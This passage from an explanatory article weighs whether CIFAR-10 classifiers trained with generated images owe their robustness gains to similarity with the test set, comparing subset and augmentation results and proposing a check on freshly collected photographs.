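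The first result is partly due to the difference in set size. If one set has a thousand times as many images as another, its closest match to any given photograph will usually be closer, whether that photograph is new or a test image. The second result could arise because typical-looking images are both easier to classify and more likely to have close matches.

The 1% result would be the most damaging, but it has to be compared with the result for a random 1%. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch experiment, 50 million images gave 64.53% and 500,000 images, or 1% of that number, gave 62.76%, without any selection by similarity to the test set. A small fraction can therefore come close to the full set for reasons unrelated to the test images.

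The developers of the leading models do not seem to have replied directly. Rebuffi and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view in 2021. They wrote that an ideal augmentation would produce samples equally likely to be close to training and test images, because such samples cover the whole distribution instead of staying near the training data. They found that the nearest neighbours of mixup, Cutout and CutMix samples were mostly training images, so the objection applies much less to mixing.

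The generated images' similarity to the test set is a problem only if they are less similar to other images of the same kind. One could check this by collecting new photographs in the same way as CIFAR-10, after the generated set was complete, and attacking the networks on them. If the networks trained with generated images kept their lead of more than ten points over the CutMix network, the gain would not be specific to the test set.
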